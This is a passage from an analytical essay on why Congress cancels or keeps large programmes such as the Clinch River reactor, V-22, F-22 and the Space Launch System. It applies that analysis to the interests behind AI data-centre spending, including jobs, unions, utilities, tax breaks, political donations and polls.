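Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress to learn why they had voted for or against the aircraft. He concluded that neither the environmental nor the economic objections alone could have stopped it, but that together they could. His first questionnaire drew few replies, and members were recalling votes from three or four years earlier, with good reason to remember their motives favourably. The votes still fit his conclusion, because environmental complaints about the sonic boom and objections to the subsidy had both circulated since 1963 without much effect on Congress.

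### The Clinch River breeder reactor

Clinch River followed a similar course over a longer period. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and in the 1960s officials expected uranium to run short. The Nixon administration agreed to build a demonstration plant in Tennessee for about $400 million, of which electric utilities promised $257 million. President Carter opposed the reactor from 1977, partly because it would produce plutonium, and vetoed a bill that authorised it, but Congress kept funding it. Reagan then supported it, as did Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican majority leader in the Senate. The House voted against it in December 1982, and the Senate ended it on 26 October 1983 by 56 votes to 40.

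The reactor was therefore cancelled under a president who supported it, after surviving one who opposed it. Its price had risen in the meantime. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) put the total at $8.8 billion. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was campaigning against the project, but even the Energy Department's estimate, about half as much, was ten times the original figure. The utilities' contribution stayed at $257 million, so their share fell from 64% of the planned cost to about 3% of Heritage's estimate. The companies that would use breeder reactors were evidently unwilling to share the added cost of building the first one.

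Until 1981 nearly all opponents of the Clinch River breeder reactor were environmentally minded Democrats, and they kept losing by small margins. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) describes how conservatives joined them. Sokolski, then a young researcher at the Heritage Foundation, testified against the reactor without the foundation's approval. When his research director objected, Sokolski asked why Heritage supported an expensive public project in the home state of Howard Baker, whom its staff disliked. Heritage changed sides within two days, and other conservative groups followed. Nader's *That Clinches It* lists the National Taxpayers Union and Heritage as opponents alongside his own group, Public Citizen, and several environmental organisations.

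Sokolski is describing his own role, so he may exaggerate the importance of one conversation, but Nader's account supports his main point that the left and right worked together. Sokolski also mentions other causes. Shortly before the vote, the Congressional Budget Office found that a plan to bring in private investors would cost more than direct funding, by almost $250 million according to Nader. Energy Department staff showed senators' aides a film of concrete exploding on contact with liquid sodium, the reactor's coolant, and several senators reportedly changed their votes after hearing about it.

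He claims a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for supporting the reactor, and others feared losing their own projects if they opposed it. If so, those bargains didn't hold. Members could accept a dam in 1979 and vote against the reactor in 1982, particularly if too many colleagues did the same for Baker's allies to punish them all. By the end the government had spent about $1.5 billion, mostly on designs and components. The companies that supplied them sent lobbyists to the Senate on the day of the vote, but the site had no large workforce to protest.

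### Weapons the executive tried to stop

Presidents sided with the suppliers in the final votes on the four civilian projects. In some weapons programmes, the executive wanted to end the programme and some members of Congress did not, so suppliers had a more direct opportunity to prevent a cut.

The B-1 bomber's suppliers initially failed to save the programme. President Carter cancelled production on 30 June 1977, two days after the House voted to pay for more aircraft. He preferred to arm older B-52 bombers with cruise missiles. The B-1's price had passed $100 million per aircraft, more than double the 1970 estimate, though much of the increase was due to inflation. Congress had already appropriated money for two more bombers, and the House at first refused Carter's request to take it back, but agreed in February 1978.

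The B-1 is usually said to have had subcontractors in 48 states. They did not stop Carter from cancelling it, but his decision left four prototypes flying and some development money in the budget, so Rockwell, the prime contractor, kept part of its team together. Ronald Reagan promised a new bomber in the 1980 campaign and ordered 100 B-1s in October 1981. The Air Force had never stopped wanting a bomber, and Reagan was raising spending on almost every kind of weapon, so the suppliers' main contribution to the revival may have been that they still existed.

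The V-22 aircraft is the strongest evidence of supplier power. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it in 1989, but Curt Weldon and other members of Congress from Texas and Pennsylvania, where its main plants were, organised to save it. Congress restored the money every year. Cheney refused to spend some of it until July 1992, when he gave way. The V-22 entered service in 2007, after several fatal crashes.

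The Marine Corps wanted the V-22 more than almost any other equipment, and its officers told Congress so while Cheney, their civilian superior, was trying to end it. A 1990 study commissioned by the Pentagon also found that the V-22 would be more cost-effective than the helicopters Cheney preferred. Legislators therefore had a respectable military argument for doing what the suppliers wanted. They had only Cheney to overcome, because President George H. W. Bush never vetoed a bill over the V-22. Cheney tried to stop the Navy's F-14 fighter in the same budget, and Congress settled for a final 18 aircraft even though the F-14 had a large factory on Long Island and determined local defenders. Unlike the Marines, who had nothing else like the V-22, the Navy had other fighters to buy.

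Supporters of the F-22 fighter faced a more committed president. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed ending production at 187 aircraft, a quarter of the 750 the Air Force had once planned. The Senate's armed services committee added $1.75 billion for seven more. President Obama threatened to veto the bill, and on 21 July the Senate removed the money by 58 votes to 40. Lockheed Martin counted suppliers in 44 states. By that count, the other six states had only 12 senators, so at least 46 of the 58 voted against a programme that employed people in their own states.

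Local interest still affected some of the votes. Chris Dodd and Patty Murray, both Democrats, voted against their party's president. Pratt & Whitney made the engines in Dodd's state, Connecticut, and Boeing made parts of the airframe in Murray's, Washington. Most states had much less work to lose. The cap was also easier to accept because it let suppliers finish the aircraft already on order, and because Gates planned to buy more F-35s, which Lockheed also built. The Air Force's leaders publicly accepted the limit. A year earlier, Gates had dismissed their predecessors, who wanted many more F-22s. The official reason was mistakes in handling nuclear weapons.

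### What separates the cancelled from the kept

| Programme | Spread of suppliers | Cost growth | Position of the executive | Organised opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | Contracts in most states, large ones in few | $4.4 billion to about $11 billion | In favour, with modest effort in 1993 | Fiscal conservatives, rival scientists | Cancelled 1993 |
| Space station | Large contracts in several states | $8 billion to over $35 billion, then a cheaper design | In favour, with intense lobbying | Budget-cutters in both parties | Kept |
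| Supersonic transport | Centred on Seattle, with subcontracts elsewhere | Past Kennedy's $750 million limit | In favour | Environmentalists, economists | Cancelled 1971 |
| Clinch River | Centred on Tennessee, with component makers elsewhere | $400 million to $4–9 billion | Carter against, Reagan in favour | Environmentalists, fiscal conservatives | Cancelled 1983 |
| B-1 | 48 states, by the usual count | Price per aircraft more than doubled | Carter against, Reagan in favour | Peace and arms-control groups | Cancelled 1977, revived 1981 |
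| V-22 | Main plants in two states, many subcontractors | Price per aircraft rose as the order shrank | Defence secretary against, Marines in favour | Little outside the Pentagon | Kept |
| F-22 | 44 states, on Lockheed's count | Price per aircraft rose as the order shrank | Against, with a veto threat | Senior senators in both parties | Capped 2009 |

The number of states with suppliers doesn't distinguish the programmes Congress kept from the others. The B-1 and F-22 had suppliers in some of the highest numbers of states, and both lost. Large contracts in several places did help the station, while most of the other programmes had determined defenders because of a few large plants. Rising costs don't distinguish the programmes either, because all of them became more expensive. Cost growth seems to matter more as an argument for opponents, and the station's managers weakened that argument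 by offering a cheaper design.

The president's position does not reliably predict whether a programme survives. Carter stopped the B-1 but could not stop Clinch River, and Nixon and Reagan failed to save programmes they supported. Opposition from both left and right is a better predictor. All three cancelled civilian programmes faced it, while the V-22 did not and survived. Only the space station survived such opposition, and it came within one vote of losing its authorisation.

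The explanation that best fits these cases is that programmes survived when a government body badly needed the product and had no acceptable substitute. NASA had no other plan for its astronauts, and the Marines had no other aircraft like the V-22. By contrast, airlines and utilities were unwilling to pay much for the supersonic transport and the breeder reactor, physicists disagreed about the collider, Carter had cruise missiles, and the Air Force had the F-35 on the way. This would also explain why suppliers sometimes seem so powerful. They do best when a determined agency gives legislators a reason besides jobs to vote their way.

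That explanation is tentative because it comes from the same seven cases it explains, and classifying some of them required judgement. The Air Force, for example, did not regard cruise missiles as a substitute for a bomber. Chance could also produce a good fit. A factor assigned to each case by coin toss would match at least six of the seven outcomes one time in 16, and someone who tried ten such factors would have an almost even chance of finding one that did.

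The cases are also famous, mostly because the votes were close or the sums were enormous. They leave out the cuts that nobody dared to propose, so the table doesn't show how often Congress cancels programmes. The cases ended at very different stages, from two unfinished prototypes to a fighter already in service, and Cohen and Noll's work on technology programmes suggests that the stage affects the chance of cancellation.

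## How the chance of cancellation changes over a programme's life

Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argued in *The Technology Pork Barrel* that a programme's politics change when it moves from research to construction. Early research costs little and employs a few scientists and engineers, so a legislator who wants to end it offends hardly anyone. A prototype or demonstration plant costs far more and brings in builders, component makers and the towns where they work. Construction is also when people tend to learn what the technology costs and how well it works, so bad news that would have ended the programme during research often comes after it has gained these defenders.

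Cohen and colleagues compared this argument with the histories of six programmes. Cohen told Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the communications satellites had been worth their cost, though she also considered photovoltaics a technical success. In her view, research money buys information about whether something will work, and officials should rearrange the programme if it probably won't. She called the other four programmes failures because officials hadn't done this, not because the programmes never succeeded commercially.

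The breeder reactor is Cohen's clearest example. By 1975 the forecasts of a uranium shortage, fast-growing electricity demand and a boom in ordinary reactors had all failed. Cohen thought officials should have gone back to small-scale research, but they pursued the Clinch River plant for another eight years and cut breeder research as the plant's cost rose. NASA similarly took money from space science to cover overruns on the shuttle. Cohen told Michaud that scientists learn from this and propose bigger projects, because small ones don't last.

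The fate of the six programmes supports only part of the argument. NASA ended most of its communications-satellite research in 1973, and the Reagan administration cut the photovoltaics budget by more than half, so the two successes had little protection. But Congress also ended three of the four failures. It cancelled the supersonic transport and Clinch River before either had a large construction workforce. In 1985, after oil prices fell, it voted to close the corporation it had created five years earlier to finance synthetic fuels. Only the shuttle continued, until 2011. In these cases suppliers seem to have been better at delaying a programme's end than at preventing it.

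### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money that nobody can recover. A rational decision-maker ignores it and compares the remaining cost with the value of the finished programme. Under this rule, it can still make sense to finish a programme that should never have started, because each payment reduces the amount left to pay.

Suppose a government approves a radar network that it expects to cost $10 billion and to be worth $12 billion. The true cost turns out to be $16 billion.

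| When the overrun becomes known | Already spent | Still to pay | Value if finished | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the design stage | $1 billion | $15 billion | $12 billion | –$3 billion |
| Halfway through construction | $8 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion | $4 billion |

At the first date the government should stop and accept the loss of $1 billion. At the second it should finish, because the programme would then lose $4 billion overall, whereas stopping would lose $8 billion. If the radar's expected value has also fallen to $6 billion by the second date, the government should stop then too. Closure costs make finishing more attractive, because the government avoids them by finishing.

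In this example, the remaining cost falls to the radar's value once the government has spent $4 billion, and after that finishing the network is better than cancelling it. A manager who hides the overrun until then will get the network finished even if legislators reason perfectly, so front-loading can work without anyone committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Legislators who understand this might still cancel at the second date, giving up $4 billion to discourage the next manager from doing the same, but the benefit would mostly go to their successors.

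Politicians also have to consider who will be blamed for waste. If they cancel the radar halfway, voters can see $8 billion of useless foundations and may blame them, whereas if they finish it, voters get a working radar and rarely learn what else the second $8 billion could have bought. In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton of Alabama defended a canal on which the government had already spent $1.1 billion by calling termination "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars", and the canal opened a few years later.

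Many voters probably see money already spent on a programme as a reason to continue it. In an experiment that Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published in 1985, participants imagined running an aircraft company that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar would not detect. A competitor already sold a better one. Of those told that the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 85% chose to spend the money, compared with 17% of those told of no earlier spending. The choices were hypothetical and nobody's job was at stake, but they suggest that voters will be receptive to a politician who refers to past spending.

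A politician who did not start the programme risks less blame for cancelling it, and can describe the cancellation as correcting someone else's mistake. If blame matters much in these decisions, a change of government should make cancellation more likely, even late in the programme.

### How often agencies and programmes end

Researchers who study survival use the hazard rate, which is the chance that a programme ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 programmes start together and 10 end in the first year, the hazard is 10%. If nine of the remaining 90 end in the second year, the hazard is still 10%, even though fewer programmes ended.

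The economist Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to die. A similar pattern among programmes would fit the idea that they entrench themselves by gaining supporters, but it can also appear when no individual programme becomes less likely to end. Suppose half of all programmes are weak, with a 20% chance of ending each year, and half are strong, with a 2% chance. The average chance among programmes still running is 11% in the first year and about 4% in the eleventh, only because most of the weak ones have ended.

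*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that 62% of federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, but its figures, 251 out of 426, give 59%. Herbert Kaufman's earlier count found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, largely because it left out those created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Lewis's data cover about 6,550 agency-years, so an agency's average chance of ending was just under 4% a year. At a constant rate of 4%, half of all agencies would be gone after about 17 years.

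These figures overstate how much government activity stopped. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if it changed its name, location and functions but kept its staff and some of its work. For instance, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board.

An agency's annual risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency. It was more than three times as high when one party had held both at the agency's creation and the other party later held both, which would raise a 4% annual risk to about 13%. A new House majority made little difference unless the presidency also changed hands.

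Lewis expected large agencies to be harder to end, as the supplier theory would suggest, but found only weak signs of it. Having a separate line in the budget, his measure of size, slightly reduced an agency's risk of being ended, but in most versions of the analysis the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The amount in the budget had no clear effect either. This is only a rough test of whether suppliers protect programmes, because an agency with a large budget may spend it on its own staff.

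*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested Downs's claim on agencies from the same period. Carpenter and Lewis argued that politicians end an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk of closure should not simply fall with age, and they found that it did not. Their model also predicts that if closing agencies costs money, they are safest when the deficit is high. A government short of cash may be unable to afford a closure, even one that would save money later.

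Berry and colleagues studied programmes, which can end while the agency that runs them survives. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were most at risk when the parties' strength in Congress had changed greatly since Congress created them. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration. Unlike Lewis, they separated programmes that ended from those that Congress restructured. However, they covered only domestic programmes, so the study excludes bomber and warship programmes.

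Both studies contradict the belief that government programmes never end, but they also help to explain why people hold it. At a hazard of 4% a year, an official who serves for four years will see only about one agency in seven end, and many of those will reappear under another name. The results on party control fit the idea that new governments escape blame for waste, although they may simply dislike what their opponents created.

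### The Constellation frigates

The US Navy's Constellation-class frigate is a recent example of what can happen once construction has started. In April 2020 the Navy gave the contract to the Italian company Fincantieri's shipyard in Marinette, Wisconsin. The design came from a Franco-Italian frigate already in service, but the Navy changed it so much that the ships became overweight and fell about three years behind schedule. Congress provided $1.28 billion for the first ship and $1.05 billion for the second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) Class Frigate Program* (2022).

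The Navy had planned at least 20 Constellation-class frigates and ordered six. On 25 November 2025 it cancelled the last four before construction on them had begun, and let work on the first two continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026) reports that the first ship was about 12% complete. The programme was more than five years old by then, but most of the construction remained.

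Navy Secretary John Phelan said that a frigate cost 80% as much as a destroyer and had 60% of the capability. This is a sound reason to cancel ships that nobody has started, but the decision on the first two should depend on the cost of finishing them. If the Navy had spent 12% of the first ship's price, finishing it would cost about 70% of a destroyer's price, which is still a poor bargain on Phelan's figures. If it had spent more than a quarter, perhaps because it bought engines and other equipment early, finishing would cost less than 60% of a destroyer's price and would make sense.

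The shipyard's workers also mattered. The Congressional Research Service says the continued work was reportedly a way to support the yard while officials decided what else it could build. The agreement also compensated Fincantieri for its existing commitments, according to a company statement quoted by Janes, a defence publisher. *US Navy taps Fincantieri to build Marine Corps landing vessels* (Kington, 2026) reports that the yard received an order for four landing ships in February 2026, and that Congress added $800 million to that programme to help with the changeover. The suppliers lost most of the frigates, but the compensation and other work for the main one probably made the cancellation easier for Wisconsin's members of Congress to accept.

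The change of party explains little here, because President Trump's first administration awarded the contract and his second cut it. But most of the delays became public under President Biden, so the new officials could still blame his administration.

By late 2026 the Navy had planned a replacement frigate, the FF(X), but its builder, the American company HII, was still waiting for a construction contract. The FF(X) uses the design of a Coast Guard ship that HII built. HII's chief executive said the company needed a contract by the end of December 2026 to launch the first ship in 2028, according to Defense Daily's *HII Says Frigate On Schedule To Be In Water By 2028*. *FF(X)* (Dimitratos, 2026) puts the Navy's plan at 79 ships by the 2060s, nearly four times as many as the 20 Constellations. In September, *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate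 Business* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that Fincantieri also wanted to build frigates for the Navy again. The cancellation therefore ended one design, but the Navy planned to spend more on frigates than before.

### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System is a large rocket for sending astronauts to the Moon. When Congress ordered it in 2010, it told NASA to use existing contracts and workers from the space shuttle and a cancelled Moon programme where practical. The rocket therefore had experienced suppliers in Alabama, Louisiana, Utah and elsewhere from the start, so it skipped the early stage Cohen and Noll described, when a programme has few defenders. Congress wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

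In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed retiring the rocket and its Orion crew capsule after their third flight and switching to commercial alternatives. It said the rocket alone cost $4 billion per launch. In 2022 NASA's inspector general had estimated $4.1 billion per launch for the rocket, capsule and ground systems together, of which the rocket's share was $2.2 billion.

Even at the lower price, the development money already spent does little to justify more flights. NASA has to build a new rocket for each launch, so the remaining cost does not shrink towards zero as it does for a radar network or a ship. The better argument for keeping the rocket was that no commercial rocket had yet carried astronauts to the Moon. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort to fund it, warned that China might get there before the Americans returned.

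Congress sided with Cruz. In July 2025 it approved $4.1 billion for the fourth and fifth missions' rockets, in the same tax and spending law that cut the clean-energy credits. Trump had proposed two months earlier to stop after the third mission, but he signed the law.

By Lewis's results on agencies, the Space Launch System should have been at high risk, because Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency when it began and Republicans controlled both in 2025. But Republican senators from Alabama and Texas had helped to create it, so the party in power in 2010 was a poor predictor of who would defend it later. The outcome supports Cohen and Noll more than the frigate does, since the suppliers had been in place for decades and Congress overruled a president of its own party. But it fits equally well with the explanation that programmes survive when the government has no acceptable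 substitute.

In April 2026 the rocket carried four astronauts around the Moon. It was still funded in late 2026, because the 2025 money is available until 2032 and the stopgap spending law continued NASA's regular funding. But NASA had cut part of the programme in February, when it dropped a more powerful upper stage that Boeing had been developing for years. That stage had cost billions of dollars and had its own suppliers, but it had never flown, and NASA could buy a smaller one that another company already made.

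## Who depends on spending on AI compute

The Space Launch System inherited its suppliers from the shuttle, whereas AI companies have had only a few years to build up theirs. Most of the AI companies' money goes to firms that employ few people near the data centres. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026) calculate the cost of a large site from a standard unit, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack costs about $3 million, and its share of the land, building, power equipment and cooling brings the total to $4.5 million. Epoch AI gets almost the same split, with computing hardware accounting for $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site.

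### Where the money goes

| Payment | Size | Who receives it | How long it lasts | After a halt to new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 67% of construction cost | Nvidia and a few other American designers, chip factories mostly in Asia, assemblers in Asia, Mexico and the United States | Repeats every few years | Falls to replacements |
| Electrical systems | 12% | Specialist manufacturers, electricians | During construction | Mostly ends |
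| Cooling | 8% | Specialist manufacturers, plumbers | During construction | Mostly ends |
| Building | 5% | Contractors and their crews | During construction, often several years | Ends with the current job |
| Land | 3% | Local landowners | Once | Ends |
| Electricity | About $0.6 billion a year per gigawatt | The local utility and its fuel suppliers | As long as the site runs | Continues |
| Operating staff | Dozens to a few hundred jobs at most large sites | Technicians and guards who live nearby | As long as the site runs | Continues |
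| Local taxes | Depends on the tax deal | Counties and school districts | Sales tax mainly during construction, property tax every year | Sales tax falls, property tax continues |

Electricity for the site costs about $590 million a year in Epoch AI's cost model, which assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site's total cost is $8.5 billion a year when construction is spread over the life of the equipment, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 7%. Raising the electricity price is therefore a weak way to discourage an AI company from building.

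Most chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, but they receive little of the money spent on AI compute. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* quotes an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that the factories making the processors receive about 3% of a data center's capital cost. Much of what a buyer pays for chips is profit for the American companies that design them.

Companies replace chips every few years, so a halt to new building would not end chip makers' sales. Suppose companies run 10 gigawatts of data centres, replace a fifth of the hardware each year, and add 5 gigawatts of new capacity a year. At $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, they spend $60 billion a year on replacements and $150 billion on new sites. A halt would cut these sales by about 70%. The existing sites would still gain computing power, because the replacement chips are faster.

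### Meta's site in Richland Parish

In July 2026 Meta committed more than $50 billion to its data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, five times its original plan. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* forecasts 7,500 construction jobs at the peak and about 1,000 permanent ones. KPEL's *Meta's Richland Parish Data Center Is Now a $50 Billion Project* reports that Meta expects to reach 1,000 only by 2036.

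That is one permanent job for every $50 million, and the true amount per job is probably higher. The finished campus should have 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, which would cost about $220 billion at Epoch AI's rate, or $70 billion without the computing hardware. Meta's figure therefore probably leaves out most of the chips.

Other sites also need far more workers during construction than afterwards. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, reports that Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, will employ more than 4,000 people at the peak of construction and just over 300 afterwards. Amazon promises 2,250 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones for $18 billion of data centres elsewhere in Louisiana. National forecasts can be much higher. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* cites a forecast by the American Edge Project, an advocacy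 group that Meta formed, of 697,000 permanent jobs. At Amazon's ratio of spending to permanent jobs, that many jobs would require almost $17 trillion of construction.

Richland Parish, one of the poorest in Louisiana, has 20,000 residents. It can't supply 7,500 builders, so most must come from elsewhere, and many will vote there. Louisiana companies had won $1.6 billion of contracts by July, about 3% of the announced total, though construction will continue for years.

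So far, tax revenue has reached more local people than permanent jobs have. The parish collected $42.9 million in sales and use tax in nine months, more than double the previous year's total, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Pelican Institute's *For the Children?*. Teachers received bonuses of up to $50,000, five times the previous year's level according to Meta (2026). But the state attributes the extra school money to sales tax during construction, so a halt would probably end the largest bonuses but leave the permanent jobs in place.

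The parish will receive less from property tax than the size of the site suggests. Meta can get 60% off its property tax if it creates 300 well-paid permanent jobs, and 80% off if it creates 500. Its servers and most of its other equipment are also exempt from sales tax. An outside estimate reported by Fortune (2026) put the tax breaks at $3.3 billion when Meta planned to spend $10 billion and create 500 permanent jobs, which works out at $6.6 million a job.

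The job forecasts come from the company and a state agency that promotes the project. Environmental and consumer groups demanded the evidence behind Meta's claims about jobs, economic benefits and electricity demand, and a judge recommended that the company hand it over. Louisiana's utility regulators voted 3 to 1 in August to reject the recommendation, according to WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026). The public has to rely on figures from a party that wants the project to continue, as with Northrop's count of districts for the B-2.

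### Unions, utilities and counties

Among the groups that defend spending on AI compute, construction unions most resemble the workforce of a weapons programme. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its members to oppose a federal ban on data-centre construction, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The union wants training programmes, fair wages and local hiring instead. Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, reports that union opposition helped to defeat data-centre bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Colorado, the sponsor of a bill to restrict data centres added tax incentives to win over the unions, but still had to withdraw it.

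The unions do not oppose every restriction. In Maine they supported a bill to study limits on data centres until legislators added a temporary ban. KCUR's *Kansas City's AI data center building boom could hurt regional job market* (2026) quotes Andrew Jonas, a union plumber who had spent three years building data centres in Kansas City, as saying that he doesn't love the buildings but they make for "damn good jobs". At a public hearing he praised the jobs but opposed a 90% tax abatement for a project in his hometown.

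How much these workers would lose from a halt depends on what other work is available. Pay on data-centre projects is about 32% higher than on other construction, according to research cited in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, and 58% of construction firms in a 2026 survey said data centres had increased competition for workers. If a halt came during a labour shortage like this one, many electricians would lose the higher pay but find other work. In a slump, their unions would presumably fight a halt harder.

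Utilities have a longer-lasting interest in AI compute spending. Regulators usually let a utility earn a return on what it builds, so a customer that needs new power plants raises its profits. Entergy, which supplies Meta's Louisiana site, has asked to build seven generating units for $12.9 billion. If regulators allowed a 10% return and shareholders supplied half the money, shareholders would earn about $645 million in the first full year.

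Entergy has worked closely with its regulators. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) found that one of its executives had twice written or edited motions for the state's utility commissioners, supporting Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (WWNO, 2026) reports that the company also asked for the final vote on the new plants to be held on 18 November, after the elections but before new commissioners took office. Commissioner Davante Lewis thought the timing was deliberate.

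The vote on Entergy's $12.9B proposal to power Meta's project slipped to December. Opponents rallied against the plan, as Alford and Jacobs (2026) report in *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*. Commissioner Davante Lewis was leaning against it and said that few people had asked him to support it, according to Lowe (2026) in *Davante Lewis leaning against Entergy’s $12.9B Meta power proposal*. His remark is weak evidence that the project lacks support, because lobbyists would probably not spend much effort on a commissioner who had already opposed the fast-track procedure. But a member of Congress with a threatened bomber factory in the district would have heard from many more people.

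Counties that already have many data centres may depend on them more than any workforce does. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres supply roughly a third of local revenue. The county taxes the computers every year, and their taxable value falls quickly as they age, so the county's revenue depends on owners replacing them. A pause on new buildings would take away future growth but little current revenue, which may be one reason Loudoun could tighten its approval rules in 2025. Closing the existing sites would require sharp cuts to schools and services or much higher taxes on homes.

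Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026) puts local tax revenue from Virginia's data centres at more than $2 billion, while the state gives up about $1.6 billion a year through its sales-tax exemption. State legislators looking for money therefore have a reason, which county supervisors do not share, to restrict the exemption.

### Chip makers, lenders and shareholders

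Chip makers would lose the most sales from a halt, but some owners of existing data centres could gain. In October 2025, cloud companies' list prices for renting a rack that cost $4.5 million to install ranged from $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used site could repay its cost in about a year at those prices, though large customers negotiate discounts. Demand for computing exceeded supply at the time, and a ban on new sites would keep capacity scarce. A company with many finished data centres might quietly accept a ban that a competitor with newly bought land would fight.

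Lenders also need the sites to keep earning money. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took a majority stake in a $27 billion financing of the first phase in Richland Parish, leaving Meta with about 20%, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Entergy, Meta strike deal that could deliver $2.6B in customer savings*. Borrowing is likely to grow, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

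The wider economy also depends on this spending, though less than the headline sums suggest. Investment in information technology, after subtracting imported equipment, accounted for about 20% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. That figure includes ordinary computers and software as well as AI. A sudden halt would also lower the value of shares that many pension funds own. Savers with no direct connection to the industry could lose money, and politicians would hear complaints within days.

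### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest pro-industry campaign group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and raised $125 million in its first months. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) names its biggest donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million together, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Leading the Future wanted national AI rules in place of separate state laws, but planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration that might not mention AI.

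The industry also funded the side that wants tighter rules. Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future's network had spent about $34 million on congressional candidates, and groups that favour stronger safeguards about $39 million, according to CNBC's totals from official filings to 20 October, cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Shipyards and aircraft makers compete for contracts, but they seldom pay to elect people who want tighter limits on their whole industry.

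The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, while a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost 39% to 35%. His defeat is poor evidence that the industry's money decided the race, because his supporters outspent the group attacking him, but other politicians may still take it as a warning.

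In the general election, the pro-industry network mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. Several of its riskier choices lost, including the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, on whom two committees spent $4.8 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Money spent on safe candidates may still buy access to them later, which election results can't measure.

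### Local costs and public opinion

People near data centres complain mainly about electricity bills, water use and the constant hum of cooling equipment. In Louisiana, Meta has agreed to pay for the infrastructure serving its site, and Entergy (2026) promises to save its customers $2.65 billion over 20 years. But Entergy also wants to buy an old gas plant, which could add $8 to $13 a month to an average bill. Entergy attributes the purchase to general growth in demand, while a consultant to the regulators blames Meta's data centre, according to KPEL's *Entergy Says New Agreement With Meta Will Save Louisiana Ratepayers Billions*.

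Recent polls asked about several different things:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Building more data centres in the United States | 66% opposed |
| ABC News | Building data centres in the respondent's community | 72% opposed |
| CNBC | Building an AI data centre within 10 miles of the respondent's home | 63% would oppose |
| CNBC | Companies pausing development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules | 52% for a pause, 32% for continuing |
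| Data for Progress | General view of AI | About 50% favourable |

The ABC figures appear in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), a partisan source, and the Data for Progress result appears in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*. If nearly everyone who opposed data centres nationally also opposed them locally, only about 6% of ABC's respondents objected solely to having them nearby, and most of the opposition is to data centres in general. Opposing data centres is different from opposing AI, which about half the public views favourably. Some respondents to CNBC's question probably wanted Congress to act more than they wanted development to stop, so support for the pause may depend on the condition attached.

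In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In earlier polls, voters ranked AI well below other issues. Both results can be true, because a voter can agree that AI matters when a pollster mentions it and still care more about prices.

### How this base differs from a weapon's

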